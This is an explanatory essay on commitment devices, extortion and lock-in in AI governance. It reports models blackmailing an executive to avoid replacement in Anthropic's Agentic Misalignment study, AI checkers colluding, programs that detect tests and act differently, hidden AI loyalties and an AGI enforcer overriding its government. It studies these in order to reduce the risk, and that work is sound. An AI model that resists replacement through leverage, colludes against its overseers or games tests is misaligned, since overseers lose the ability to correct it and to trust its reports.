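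In prisoner's dilemma experiments, Duclaux and colleagues varied how much simple programs could learn about each other. More transparency increased both the cooperation that an equilibrium could support and the cooperation that emerged as successful programs spread. They treat this as a danger, because AI systems that are supposed to check each other could cooperate against the people relying on them. The same danger would apply to an AI enforcer, which might find it easier to collude with the models it policed if they could read each other's code.

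### From programs to governments

A program in these games controls its player's action, and the other side sees all of it. A government can publish its laws and budget, but it can't show a rival its secret orders or how its leader will decide in a crisis. It can also abandon a commitment, as the United States did when it left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, after a change of president, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits.

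Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each side can replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but acts differently, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the original game without programs. In the payoff table, this means that both race. B's response can't depend on what A will really do, so A may as well race, and the same is true for B. Testing A's program on sample cases doesn't solve this if A can recognise the tests and behave differently the rest of the time.

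The theorem also suggests a more modest aim, which is to ensure that A can't make the changes that matter without B noticing. B then wouldn't need to see A's whole decision procedure. A and B could have a machine carry out the commitment instead of a government. For example, a jointly built server could issue next month's chip licences only if inspectors had found no breach by either side. Both sides could read the server's code and watch it run. A could still seize the server, break the circuits that check the licences, or use hidden chips, so the commitment would be only as reliable as the inspections described earlier.

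Such a device could also help parties that have secrets to protect. A might want to prove that it is ahead but fear that B would use the proof against it. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* considers devices that reveal a secret only if the other side has made a suitable commitment. It gives examples in which this allows a fully efficient deal that would be impossible if each side could only reveal its secret unconditionally or keep it. In principle, this could avoid some of the losses in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which assumes that parties can misreport their values. However, the device would have to be able to check the secret, which might be possible for A's score on a test but would not be for how much a president values a pause.

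An AI delegate's promise has a similar weakness. A could let B read the delegate's instructions and the hash of its parameters, and B could use recomputation to confirm that the same model was still answering. But A could later give the delegate new instructions, replace it with another model, or ignore what it says. The promise binds A only if the delegate controls something that matters, such as the chip licences, and A's staff can't alter or bypass the delegate.

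But if nobody could alter the delegate, a mistake in its instructions could become permanent. A and B could instead require both sides' keys for any change and set a date when the delegate's authority ends. Until then, A could get out of its promise only with B's consent or by breaking into the machine, so B would need the machine to have sensors that A couldn't switch off.

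## Extortion by commitment

The jointly controlled machine in the previous section binds A only because A agreed to it. A could also build its own machine without asking B and program it to attack B's data centres unless B pays. A party that can bind itself can make its threats as believable as its promises, which is why Forethought considers commitment tools potentially dangerous.

### What counts as extortion

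Extortion means gaining a concession by committing to a harm one would otherwise have no reason to carry out. It is easy to confuse with other kinds of pressure.

| Kind of pressure | What A tells B | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion | "Pay me, or I'll wreck your data centre." | A has no other reason to wreck it, and B would be better off if A had never turned up |
| Deterrence | "If you attack my data centre, I'll attack yours." | B loses nothing as long as it leaves A alone |
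| Hard bargaining | "Open two more sites to inspectors, or I won't sign." | If B refuses, it is back where it started |
| Lawful penalty | "You broke the treaty, so you lose your deposit." | B accepted the penalty when it signed |

Deterrence can require the same kind of commitment as extortion, because A may gain nothing by retaliating after an attack. A is deterring B if it demands only that B leave it alone, and extorting B if it demands something it has no claim to, though the two sides may disagree about who has a claim to what.

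Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project is a borderline case of extortion. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of sabotage would deter states from trying to dominate AI. Suppose A tells B to stop a training run or A will sabotage it, and A would lose 1 unit by carrying out the sabotage. If A expects to lose 3 units from the run, through an accident or a loss of security, it would sabotage the run even without a commitment, so it is only warning B. If A expects to lose only 0.5 units from the run, it has no reason to sabotage it unless it has committed itself to doing so, and the threat fits the definition of extortion.

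B can't see which number A believes, and A would claim 3 in either case. A's demands are better evidence of its belief than its claims are. If A offers to leave the run alone in return for a share of the profits, it evidently doesn't think the run is too dangerous to allow.

### How a threat becomes a race

Suppose A threatens to destroy 5 of B's value, at a cost of 1 to itself, unless B pays 2.

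| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| B pays | +2 | −2 |
| B refuses and A backs down | 0 | 0 |
| B refuses and A carries out the threat | −1 | −5 |

Without a commitment, A's threat isn't credible, because B knows that A does better by backing down once B has refused. But if A has set up a machine that will attack automatically if B refuses, B loses 2 by giving in and 5 by refusing, so it gives in.

B can prevent this by binding itself never to pay. If A sees that B has done so, A gains nothing by making the threat, because carrying it out would cost A 1. The outcome depends on who binds first. If both bind before either has seen the other's commitment, the machine attacks, and A loses 1 and B loses 5.

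Each side can still have good reason to take that risk. Suppose each expects the other to bind first if it waits, so that waiting gives A 0 and costs B 2. Let s be the chance that B has already bound itself to refuse. If A binds now, it gets on average

2(1 − s) − s = 2 − 3s

which is better than waiting if s is below two thirds. Let r be the chance that A has already bound itself to attack. If B binds now, it loses 5r on average, which is better than losing 2 if r is below 40%. If each puts the chance at 30%, both bind, and the attack happens.

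This is a commitment race, a contest to bind oneself first so that others must adapt. Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up its freedom to retreat, as long as the other side finds out in time. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, was a commitment device of this general kind, though its purpose was retaliation, not extortion. It could send out the order for nuclear retaliation even if an attack had killed the country's leaders, although duty officers in a bunker still had to take part. The Soviet government kept it secret, so it could not deter an enemy that did not know about it.

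Daniel Kokotajlo applied the idea to AI in *The Commitment Races problem*, a 2019 post. He argues that agents who care only about consequences are both "bullies" and "cowards". They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and give in to credible threats unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. They would all benefit from learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing early. In his account, an agent moves first if it commits before learning what the other has committed to, regardless of which one commits earlier in time.

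Even commitments meant for self-defence can clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that bind themselves to punish bullying but disagree about which demands are fair. That disagreement could be small, as the earlier negotiation over pace and disclosure shows. When A would score 6 without a deal, the Nash bargaining solution gives A 8 and B about 4.7. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain, gives A about 8.2 and B about 4.1. If A has bound itself to punish any offer below 8.2, and B any offer below 4.7, no deal can satisfy both.

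### Whether better tools would mean more extortion

The argument against commitment tools has three premises:

1. A threat works only if the target believes it, and commitment tools make threats easier to believe.
2. Verification lets the party making a threat prove that its commitment is real.
3. Binding first pays, and AI systems could bind themselves much faster than governments do.

If these are all true, better tools may lead to more extortion, and to more clashes between commitments.

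One objection to the claim about credibility is that B can use the same tools to make its refusal believable. A single published refusal also protects B from everyone, while A has to prepare a separate threat for each target. But the refusal only protects B if B commits before A does, because once A has committed, B loses 5 by refusing. A also needs a means of doing harm, as well as a way to bind itself. A server that issues chip licences, for example, can leave chips idle but can't sabotage a power station.

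A may also find it hard to prove that its threat is real. To convince B that a piece of software would cripple B's data centre, A might have to reveal enough of the software for B to fix the weakness it exploits. Treaty inspectors wouldn't help, since they answer only the questions both sides have agreed on. But A could let B read the code that will trigger the attack, and A might eventually be able to prove that the attack would work without revealing how.

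Speed can cause clashes or prevent them, and faster tools reduce clashes only if checking speeds up more than committing does. Suppose A and B each plan to commit irrevocably at a random moment within the next 30 days, but will hold back if they see that the other has already committed. If checking a commitment takes 3 days, there is a 19% chance that both commit. If checking takes an hour, the chance falls to about 0.3%. But if AI systems also shorten the period in which both plan to commit from 30 days to 10 hours, the chance rises back to 19%.

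A more general objection is that people rarely make brutal threats today, so AI systems might not either. Kokotajlo replies that people can't easily make unbreakable commitments, whereas an AI system might be able to make one by altering its own code. Some AI systems may also be hard to retaliate against, or have little reputation to lose. He isn't certain that the problem is a big one. His reply seems stronger for governments than for companies, because a company can go to the police, and a verifiable commitment to harm it would be excellent evidence.

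### Extortion without an open threat

A party can extort through its pattern of behaviour, without announcing anything. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed this for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012). They discovered "zero-determinant" strategies, named after a step in the proof that sets a matrix determinant to zero. These strategies force a fixed relationship between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does.

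With the payoff table for A and B, one such strategy is very simple. After any round in which B slowed, A slows with a 60% chance. After any round in which B raced, A races. In this table, slowing always costs a developer 1 and gives its rival 3. If B slows in a fraction x of the rounds, A slows in 0.6x of them, so over a long game their average scores are

A: 1 − 0.6x + 3x = 1 + 2.4x

B: 1 − x + 1.8x = 1 + 0.8x

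Each developer would get 1 from racing. Whatever B does, A's gain over that amount is three times B's. B does best by slowing every time, which gives A 3.4 and B 1.8, although they could have had 3 each. If both developers use the strategy, they end up racing permanently.

An opponent that only adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score will end up slowing every time, which is what A wants. An opponent that understands the strategy can refuse to cooperate until A offers better terms. It then gets 1 instead of 1.8, but A gets 1 instead of 3.4, so A has more to lose from a standoff.

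People often refuse to give in to extortion. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014), Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski paired people with computer programs that used either extortionate or generous strategies. The extortionate programs outscored the people they played but earned less than the generous programs did, because people were willing to lose money to punish unfairness.

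Wang and colleagues found the opposite in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), which used much longer games and told people they were playing a computer. People may have seen no point in punishing a program that would never change. If so, an AI delegate known to be unable to change its strategy could extort more than a human negotiator.

Extortion does less well in simulated populations where successful strategies spread. Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze reported in 2013 that zero-determinant strategies were unstable in such populations, partly because they do badly against each other. This finding offers little reassurance when only two governments are negotiating, because there is no population for strategies to spread through.

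### Refusing, waiting and requiring consent

A policy of refusal doesn't have to be absolute. In the basic example, A gains on average from making the threat only if B pays more than a third of the time. If B pays slightly less often than that and A makes the threat anyway, B loses about 4 on average, compared with 5 if it always refused. To keep the threat unprofitable, B has to pay less often as the demand rises, and no more than a fifth of the time if A asks for 4.

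B's policy of refusal fails if A commits to its threat before learning of the policy. It also fails if A gains something else by carrying out the threat. A third developer might see the attack and give in at once, and if that concession is worth more than 1 to A, B's refusal no longer deters A. B must also decide what to refuse. If B ignored every threat, it would also ignore an honest warning about sabotage, but making an exception for warnings would give A a reason to present its demand as one.

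**Conditional commitments**, which depend on what the other side has committed to, are meant to prevent clashes. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group working to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, gives an example in its April 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, and because checking takes time, neither sees the other's commitment until it is too late. Each could instead demand 60% only if the other hadn't made an incompatible commitment. But promising to back down gives a rival a reason to demand more, so an AI may prefer an unconditional demand.

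A compulsory waiting period has a similar weakness. If every commitment took effect only after 30 days, both sides would have time to see that their commitments clash and withdraw them. But each might wait until the last day for the other to withdraw first.

**Tools that bind only by mutual consent**, such as the jointly built server that issues chip licences, seem much safer, because B would never agree to a machine that attacks it for not paying. But A can still build a private machine, and no treaty can reliably stop A from writing code on its own computers. A rule against all one-sided commitments would also prevent B from committing to refuse. And if A is much stronger, it may be able to pressure B into consenting to very poor terms, such as the program equilibrium that gave A 3.6 and B 1.2.

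### Diverting a threat to a harmless target

Another defence accepts that threats will happen and tries to make failed threats harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* then suggested giving an agent an extra, "meaningless" goal that would act as a decoy for threats.

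*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob has already made his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements, and Alice knows this. She can therefore threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, she loses the same $100, but Bob's business is unharmed.

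In the basic example, B's delegate would treat A burning 1 of its own money as seriously as A destroying 5 of B's value. If both sides commit without seeing the other's commitment, A still loses 1 but B loses nothing. To give A a reason to choose the harmless threat, the delegate could respond in the same way if A threatened to burn only 0.9. But B still pays 2 when the delegate gives in, so a surrogate goal reduces the damage from failed extortion and leaves successful extortion as profitable as before.

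Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how the parties bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, however they would have bargained without it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives a two-sided example. Two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each can demand it or hold back. If both demand it, their armies fight and each country loses 3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 1. Both raise armies, because a country without one would lose 5 to an armed neighbour.

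The two parliaments could tell their delegates to send the country's leader without an army, and to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as war. The delegates then face the same choices with the same scores, so they should bargain as before. But a clash now leaves each country with 1 instead of −3. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each side makes the demand a quarter of the time, so they clash one time in 16. The change therefore raises each country's average result from 0.75 to 1. Each parliament's instruction takes effect only if the other gives the same one, since otherwise the other country could send its army.

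Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that if each side expects its rival to back down, neither will see a compromise as an improvement. Binding commitments and side payments can solve this problem without the countries having to agree on who would have won. In one of the paper's examples, they reduce each side's loss from 9 to 2 if neither gives way. A side that wins outright still gets 5, a side that gives way gets 3 instead of 1, and each gets 4 instead of 3 if both give way. Every new score is half the old one plus 2.5, so the incentives stay the same. In randomly generated games, allowing such payments made safe improvements substantially more common.

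*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes a related method called renegotiation. Each side makes its usual demand, but if the demands clash and both sides use programs that can renegotiate, they switch to a less destructive outcome. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two agents are negotiating over the values of a future superintelligence. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and backs its demand with a doomsday device. With renegotiation, they would still struggle for control, but without the device.

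These methods can fail in several ways:

- **Harder demands.** If a failed threat costs less, each side may demand more. The other side can foresee this and refuse to take part.
- **Rival improvements.** The parties may insist on different safe improvements, which recreates the bargaining problem one level up.
- **Private information.** Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, warns that the parties may not know how attractive a threat against each goal is to the other side. B can't match the two threats if it doesn't know what carrying them out would cost A.
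- **Useful harm.** Wrecking a rival's data centre could help A win a race, while burning money could not. A would then prefer the real threat unless the harmless one were cheaper or worked more often.
- **Bad timing.** Surrogate goals may work only if a party adopts them before it makes other commitments. A developer could also rule them out by accident, for example by forbidding its AI to change its values when no human is available to approve the change.

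### How AI agents handle threats

Language models have responded erratically to threats. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios, each with a harmful threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. In preliminary tests, some models seemed never to give in. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to harmful ones. The researchers had to rewrite the instructions to get more sensible behaviour before they could test surrogate goals.

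Simply telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Splitting the job into three steps worked much better. The model first checked whether it faced a threat to burn money. If so, it rewrote the threat as the equivalent harmful one, then responded to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation that didn't mention surrogate goals. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, matched the intended responses about as well but had more side effects. In situations where money might be burned but nobody was making a threat, fine-tuning changed the model's decisions by about 9%, compared with 1–5% for the three-step method.

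These tests used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now very old. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas real targets have other options, such as running advertisements to counter Alice's. The scenarios also supplied the threats, so the experiment can't show whether a real opponent would switch to the harmless threat.

Models have also made threats in experiments. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a model working for a fictional company learned from emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. Nothing bound the models to carry out their threats.

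Researchers have only begun to test how models handle binding commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to look for cases where models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, including when a user asks for such a commitment. Its *Summer Update 2026* reports that outside experts at a February workshop stressed the need to test models for unambiguously bad behaviour. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) explains how researchers might build these tests. Developers and governments could run them before they let a delegate bind anyone, because a delegate that makes an irrevocable commitment whenever its principal asks could start a conflict even if it never threatens anyone on its own initiative.

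## Locking in decisions or power too early

Binding commitments can do lasting harm even if nobody makes a threat. Suppose developers A and B sign a fair deal, build a machine to enforce it, and discover ten years later that they limited the wrong thing. If nobody can alter the machine, they cannot correct the mistake. This is lock-in, a state of affairs so durable that later, better-informed people cannot change it.

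An arrangement can last a long time or shape later choices without being locked in, as long as people can still change it. The US Constitution has lasted for over two centuries, but Americans have amended it 27 times and could do so again. If the first AI treaty uses FLOP as its measure, later treaties will probably use it too, because inspectors will already have the equipment. This is path dependence rather than lock-in, since governments could still switch to a better measure if they were willing to pay for the change.

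Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, uses a different definition. It counts a feature of the world as locked in once its long-run outcome, previously quite uncertain, has narrowed to far fewer possibilities. By that standard, a society that has thought hard and is unlikely to change its mind is also locked in, though this is much less worrying than a hastily written treaty.

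William MacAskill prefers their definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), and concludes that lock-in is a strong form of path dependence with no sharp boundary. He says an event matters in this way if it could easily have gone differently, its effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it predictably changes how good the future is likely to be. He objects to definitions based on what people cannot change, because a ruler might be able to reverse a policy but never choose to. The ruler's subjects could not change it, though, so for them it would be locked in under both definitions.

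### Treaties that never wear out

Governments have several ways out of a treaty. They can reinterpret it, as the Reagan administration did in 1985 when it announced a reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that would allow tests of missile defences in space. New leaders can drop what earlier ones signed. A government can also withdraw formally. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had no end date, but the United States left it in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia said in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty. These exits make treaties less reliable, but they also let people get rid of bad ones.

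Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could close off all these ways out. MacAskill describes how a dominant power could make a constitution permanent by training an AGI to enforce it and giving that AGI authority over the police and military AI systems. The power would store copies of the AGI in many places and occasionally restart the original to check that newer copies still had the same goals. Two countries could do the same with a treaty if each could verify that all the other's military and police AI would obey it. The original AGI would then settle disputes over the treaty's meaning, and if a new president wanted to leave, the country's military and police AI would refuse to help.

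Finnveden and his co-authors make three claims about whether this is feasible:

- **AGI could preserve detailed goals without loss.** If each copy of a file has an independent 1% chance of corruption, a majority vote among five copies goes wrong only about once in 100,000 times.
- **Institutions run by AGI could keep pursuing those goals.** An AI system that goes on learning might change its values, so the institution could reset it often or let several copies vote.
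- **Such an institution could last for millions of years.** This would require a large majority of the world's economic and military powers to set it up and let it defend itself.

They are least sure of the second claim, because nobody yet knows how to reliably give an advanced AI system the intended goals. They claim only that such institutions are possible, and acknowledge that almost nobody may want to build one that couldn't be changed later. A treaty between A and B alone would fall far short of the third condition.

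But a weak arrangement could gradually become permanent, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who are secure for 10 years could use that time to secure their power for another 20, then another 40. Suppose a group has a 10% chance of losing power in its first decade. If the risk stays at 10% a decade, the group has a 35% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting 500 years. If it halves the risk every decade, it has an 81% chance of never losing power.

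### Why early terms are likely to be bad

The people who sign the first agreements will know less about AI than those who come later. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes how Russia gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth in the 1990s. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and had no experience of shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

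Early terms will also reflect which side is stronger during the talks. If A is ahead, it may insist on a program that gives it 3.6 and B 1.2. In an ordinary treaty, B could ask for better terms once it had caught up, but a permanent enforcer would keep giving A the larger share even after A had lost its lead.

The terms would bind people who had no say in them, including people in other countries and future generations. Thomas Jefferson thought this made any perpetual law illegitimate. He told James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, so every constitution should expire after 19 years.

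Finally, the longer an agreement lasts, the more likely its terms are to become seriously wrong. If there is a 5% chance each year that some discovery makes them so, the chance is 40% over 10 years and 92% over 50. The annual chance could be much higher while AI is advancing quickly.

These arguments are weaker for some commitments. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, for example, would probably still look sensible in 50 years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that some permanence may be necessary to protect things like basic rights, since otherwise somebody worse could make their own rules permanent.

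### Waiting can settle the future too

Refusing to make a binding deal can also lock in decisions, because one side may win the AI race and decide everything alone, leaving the loser unable to revise the outcome. Forethought illustrates this with two powers that each control 10 units of resources. Without a deal, the winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Each power cares about orders of magnitude, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000. An even chance of winning is therefore worth the same as a guaranteed 100 units, the square root of 10,000 × 1. Both powers would do better by agreeing to an even split, which would guarantee each of them 5,000.

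The chance to make such a deal shrinks as one side pulls ahead. If A's chance of winning is p, A will refuse anything below 10⁴ᵖ units. That leaves up to 9,900 units for B at even odds, about 6,000 when A's chance is 90%, and about 900 when it is 99%. A stops accepting an even split when its chance reaches about 92%. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* therefore argues that deals made while neither side knows who will win tend to reflect mutual benefit more than bargaining power.

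This is a good reply to the view that waiting is neutral, but it works only if the two powers roughly agree on the odds, and the US government does not seem to think they are even. The deal also has to hold once A is able to take everything, which requires the kind of enforcement that makes lock-in possible. Forethought considers a joint military run by AI systems, for example, and accepts that such mechanisms would be largely untested when the parties had to rely on them.

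The argument also supports only early commitments that leave most later choices open, such as a promise that neither side will take everything, and not a detailed rulebook for AI. Forethought suggests capping the share of future resources that anyone can sign away, perhaps at 10%. It also suggests a clause that voids a deal if an AI model chosen in advance later finds that the parties misjudged the deal, given what they could have known. The choice of model would then be very important, and whoever trained it would have a strong reason to influence its answer.

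### Easy to leave or impossible to leave

An agreement that is easy to leave gives little reassurance. In the payoff table, if A can leave without warning, it can start racing while B is still slowing and get a payoff of 4 without breaking any rule. But if nobody can ever leave, both are stuck with any mistakes they made in the agreement.

A notice period helps with both problems. If A has to announce that it is leaving and keep to the limit until the notice runs out, both developers can start racing on the same day and get 1 each. A then gains nothing by leaving, unless it now thinks the deal is worse than a race. This works only if inspections continue during the notice period and A can't use the time to stockpile chips.

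Expiry dates involve a different trade-off, because shorter terms remove mistakes sooner but also end more good deals. Suppose a good deal has a 10% chance of failing at each renewal, because of an election or an unrelated quarrel. Over 30 years, a deal with ten-year terms needs two renewals and has an 81% chance of surviving. With five-year terms the chance is 59%, and with one-year terms it is about 5%.

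A deal can also break down before it expires. Both developers would race in the final round, because nobody could punish them afterwards. Expecting this, they could also race in the round before, and so on back to the first. Cash payments to a rival could break down the same way. If there is instead a chance r that the deal continues after each round, keeping it is at least as good as cheating when rδ ≥ 1/3. With δ at 0.5, both must expect at least a two-thirds chance of renewal after each round. Forethought adds that the parties may race near the end of a term to strengthen their position for the next talks.

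### Five clauses for a compute limit

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Parties to such a treaty would have five ways to keep the limit open to change.

| Clause | What it would mean for the limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset | The ban ends after five years unless both sides renew it | Either side can end a good deal by doing nothing |
| Review date | Officials reconsider the number every two years, but it stays until they agree on another | Deadlock preserves the old number |
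| Adjustable threshold | The parties can change the number within months, without a new treaty | Whoever controls the vote controls the limit |
| Withdrawal notice | A party can leave after 12 months, with inspections continuing until then | A party can prepare to race while it waits |
| Narrow scope | The treaty covers large training runs and nothing else | Developers move to work it leaves out, such as heavier use of inference |

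The New START nuclear arms treaty came into force in 2011 with a sunset clause that limited it to ten years plus one extension of up to five. The United States and Russia used the extension in 2021, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no replacement. If a compute limit had a similar clause, a government that wanted to escape it would only have to stall talks on a replacement until the limit expired.

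The Non-Proliferation Treaty required a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period or periods. A majority could decide, but the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995* says that the parties wanted consensus if possible. On 11 May 1995 they extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote, according to the Acronym Institute (1995). The extension was part of a package that included a decision to keep holding review conferences every five years (NPT Review and Extension Conference, *Strengthening the Review Process for the Treaty*, 1995). The Acronym Institute notes that many argued afterwards that the extension depended on the rest of the package.

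Making the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent meant that no country had to prepare for its end, but countries without nuclear weapons lost the option of threatening to let it lapse if the nuclear powers failed to disarm. The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document, and the treaty still recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that tested a device before 1967. A permanent compute treaty could similarly preserve a division between the countries that had frontier models when it was signed and everyone else.

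The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, offers a better model for changing a number in a treaty. Its parties can tighten the schedule for any chemical it already covers. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing countries can approve a change that binds everyone, normally within about six months. The original text required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a complete phase-out by 1996. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each country has to ratify.

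A compute limit would need frequent cuts as training became more efficient. The United States and China would be unlikely to let other countries outvote them, and if each had a veto, the treaty's default would apply whenever they disagreed. If the default were to leave the limit unchanged, either country could weaken the treaty by blocking a cut, whereas if the limit halved each year unless both agreed to stop, either could keep the cuts going.

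Raising the limit is also harder to undo than lowering it, because a model trained under a higher limit still exists after the limit comes down. The parties could therefore make the limit easy to lower and hard to raise, although one that was too strict would block useful models until it was raised. The Montreal Protocol had the further advantage that manufacturers could develop substitutes for CFCs, whereas there is no obvious substitute for training a frontier model.

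Withdrawal rules have to work even when a state wants what the treaty bans. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice to leave. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended it one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it claimed that it needed to wait only one more day to leave, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon.

*Article XV* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty against superintelligence would make leaving the treaty much less useful. Before leaving, a state would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. It would remain subject to what the draft calls "Protective Actions" if it later seemed to be pursuing superintelligence. These terms would deter opportunists, but a state that sincerely thought the threshold was wrong could do little except try to persuade the others. A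 treaty with such strict exit terms therefore needs an especially good revision procedure.

Temporary terms can make governments more willing to sign. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Intelsat began under interim agreements, which helped bring in countries other than the United States. Talks on permanent terms began after five years, and those terms took effect four years later.

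Nine years might be far too long for AI. Forethought suggests a law could instead expire once a certain amount of computation has been done. A compute treaty could require a review whenever the world's stock of AI chips doubled, so faster progress would make reviews come sooner.

### Secret coordination and seizures of power

A small group could use the same technology to take power and keep it. Coup plotters also have a coordination problem, because anyone they try to recruit might report them. If they have to approach 20 officers and each has a 10% chance of reporting the plot, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. A confidential mediator could reduce this risk by revealing the plotters to each other only once enough of them had agreed to take part.

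AI could also reduce the number of people a coup needs. In a report summarised by Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar identify three ways this might happen. Leaders could make AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to institutions, someone could build in loyalties that nobody else can detect, or a small group could keep the most dangerous abilities to itself. Their suggested defences include AI systems that follow the law and refuse to help with coups, several suppliers for military AI, and security that restricts even senior executives.

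A group that took power this way might be very hard to remove. Finnveden and his co-authors cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged. This suggests that most dictators lose power for reasons other than aging. Soldiers may refuse orders or crowds may become too large to control, and loyal AI systems could prevent both.

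If a slowdown agreement closed every frontier AI project except one, that project would be worth seizing, because whoever captured it would have no rival. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* recommends that a single international project have a monopoly on AGI, and that it also prevent the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. The monopoly makes preventing dictatorship both harder and more important.

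Wide access to coordination technology would help somewhat. Small groups with clear interests already find it fairly easy to cooperate, so large groups probably have more to gain. Public funding could give courts, opposition parties and citizens' groups the same tools as wealthy users. But people plotting a coup would have those tools too, and they might succeed before millions of people could organise against them.

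Openness is a better way to separate good uses from bad ones, because a citizens' assembly can publish its discussions and a conspiracy can't. Forethought thinks that transparent facilitation has little potential for misuse. But dissidents under a dictatorship need secrecy as much as plotters do, and A and B need it to protect their methods. As a compromise, a mediator for an AI treaty could publish who uses it and what subjects it may discuss, while keeping the discussions secret. This rule would cover official mediators but not a private copy that plotters ran themselves.

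### Testing the rules before adopting them

Before signing a treaty, officials could also check how it might be abused. Forethought's proposed "governance dynamics analyser" would read a draft charter and model who would hold power and what each party would want and know. It would then forecast how the arrangement might develop, search for ways to exploit it, and suggest safer wording that preserved the drafters' intentions.

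The server renews chip licences when any two of A's government, B's government and a neutral agency sign. If a clause let A's government appoint the agency's head after the post had been vacant for 60 days, A's government could block every candidate for that long, appoint an ally, and control two of the three signatures. It could then renew licences for its own chips and withhold them from B's. The analyser should detect this and might propose that a deputy take over instead.

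Forethought proposes this design but reports no test of it. It suggests checking the tool's forecasts against what happened in open-source projects and online organisations that often change their rules, and simulating draft rules with hostile participants. Those organisations are useful for practice, but few people would spend years trying to subvert them. The tool would also have to be very reliable, because an attacker may need only one loophole. If a charter has ten loopholes and the tool has an independent 90% chance of finding each, it has about a 35% chance of finding them all.

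The tool would also help attackers find loopholes, which is why Forethought wants it to be widely available. Wide access is most useful before a treaty takes effect, when anyone who finds a loophole can still get it closed. Afterwards, a more capable analyser may find weaknesses that the first one missed. The parties can fix these if they can amend the treaty quickly, but otherwise publishing them mainly helps whoever wants to exploit them.
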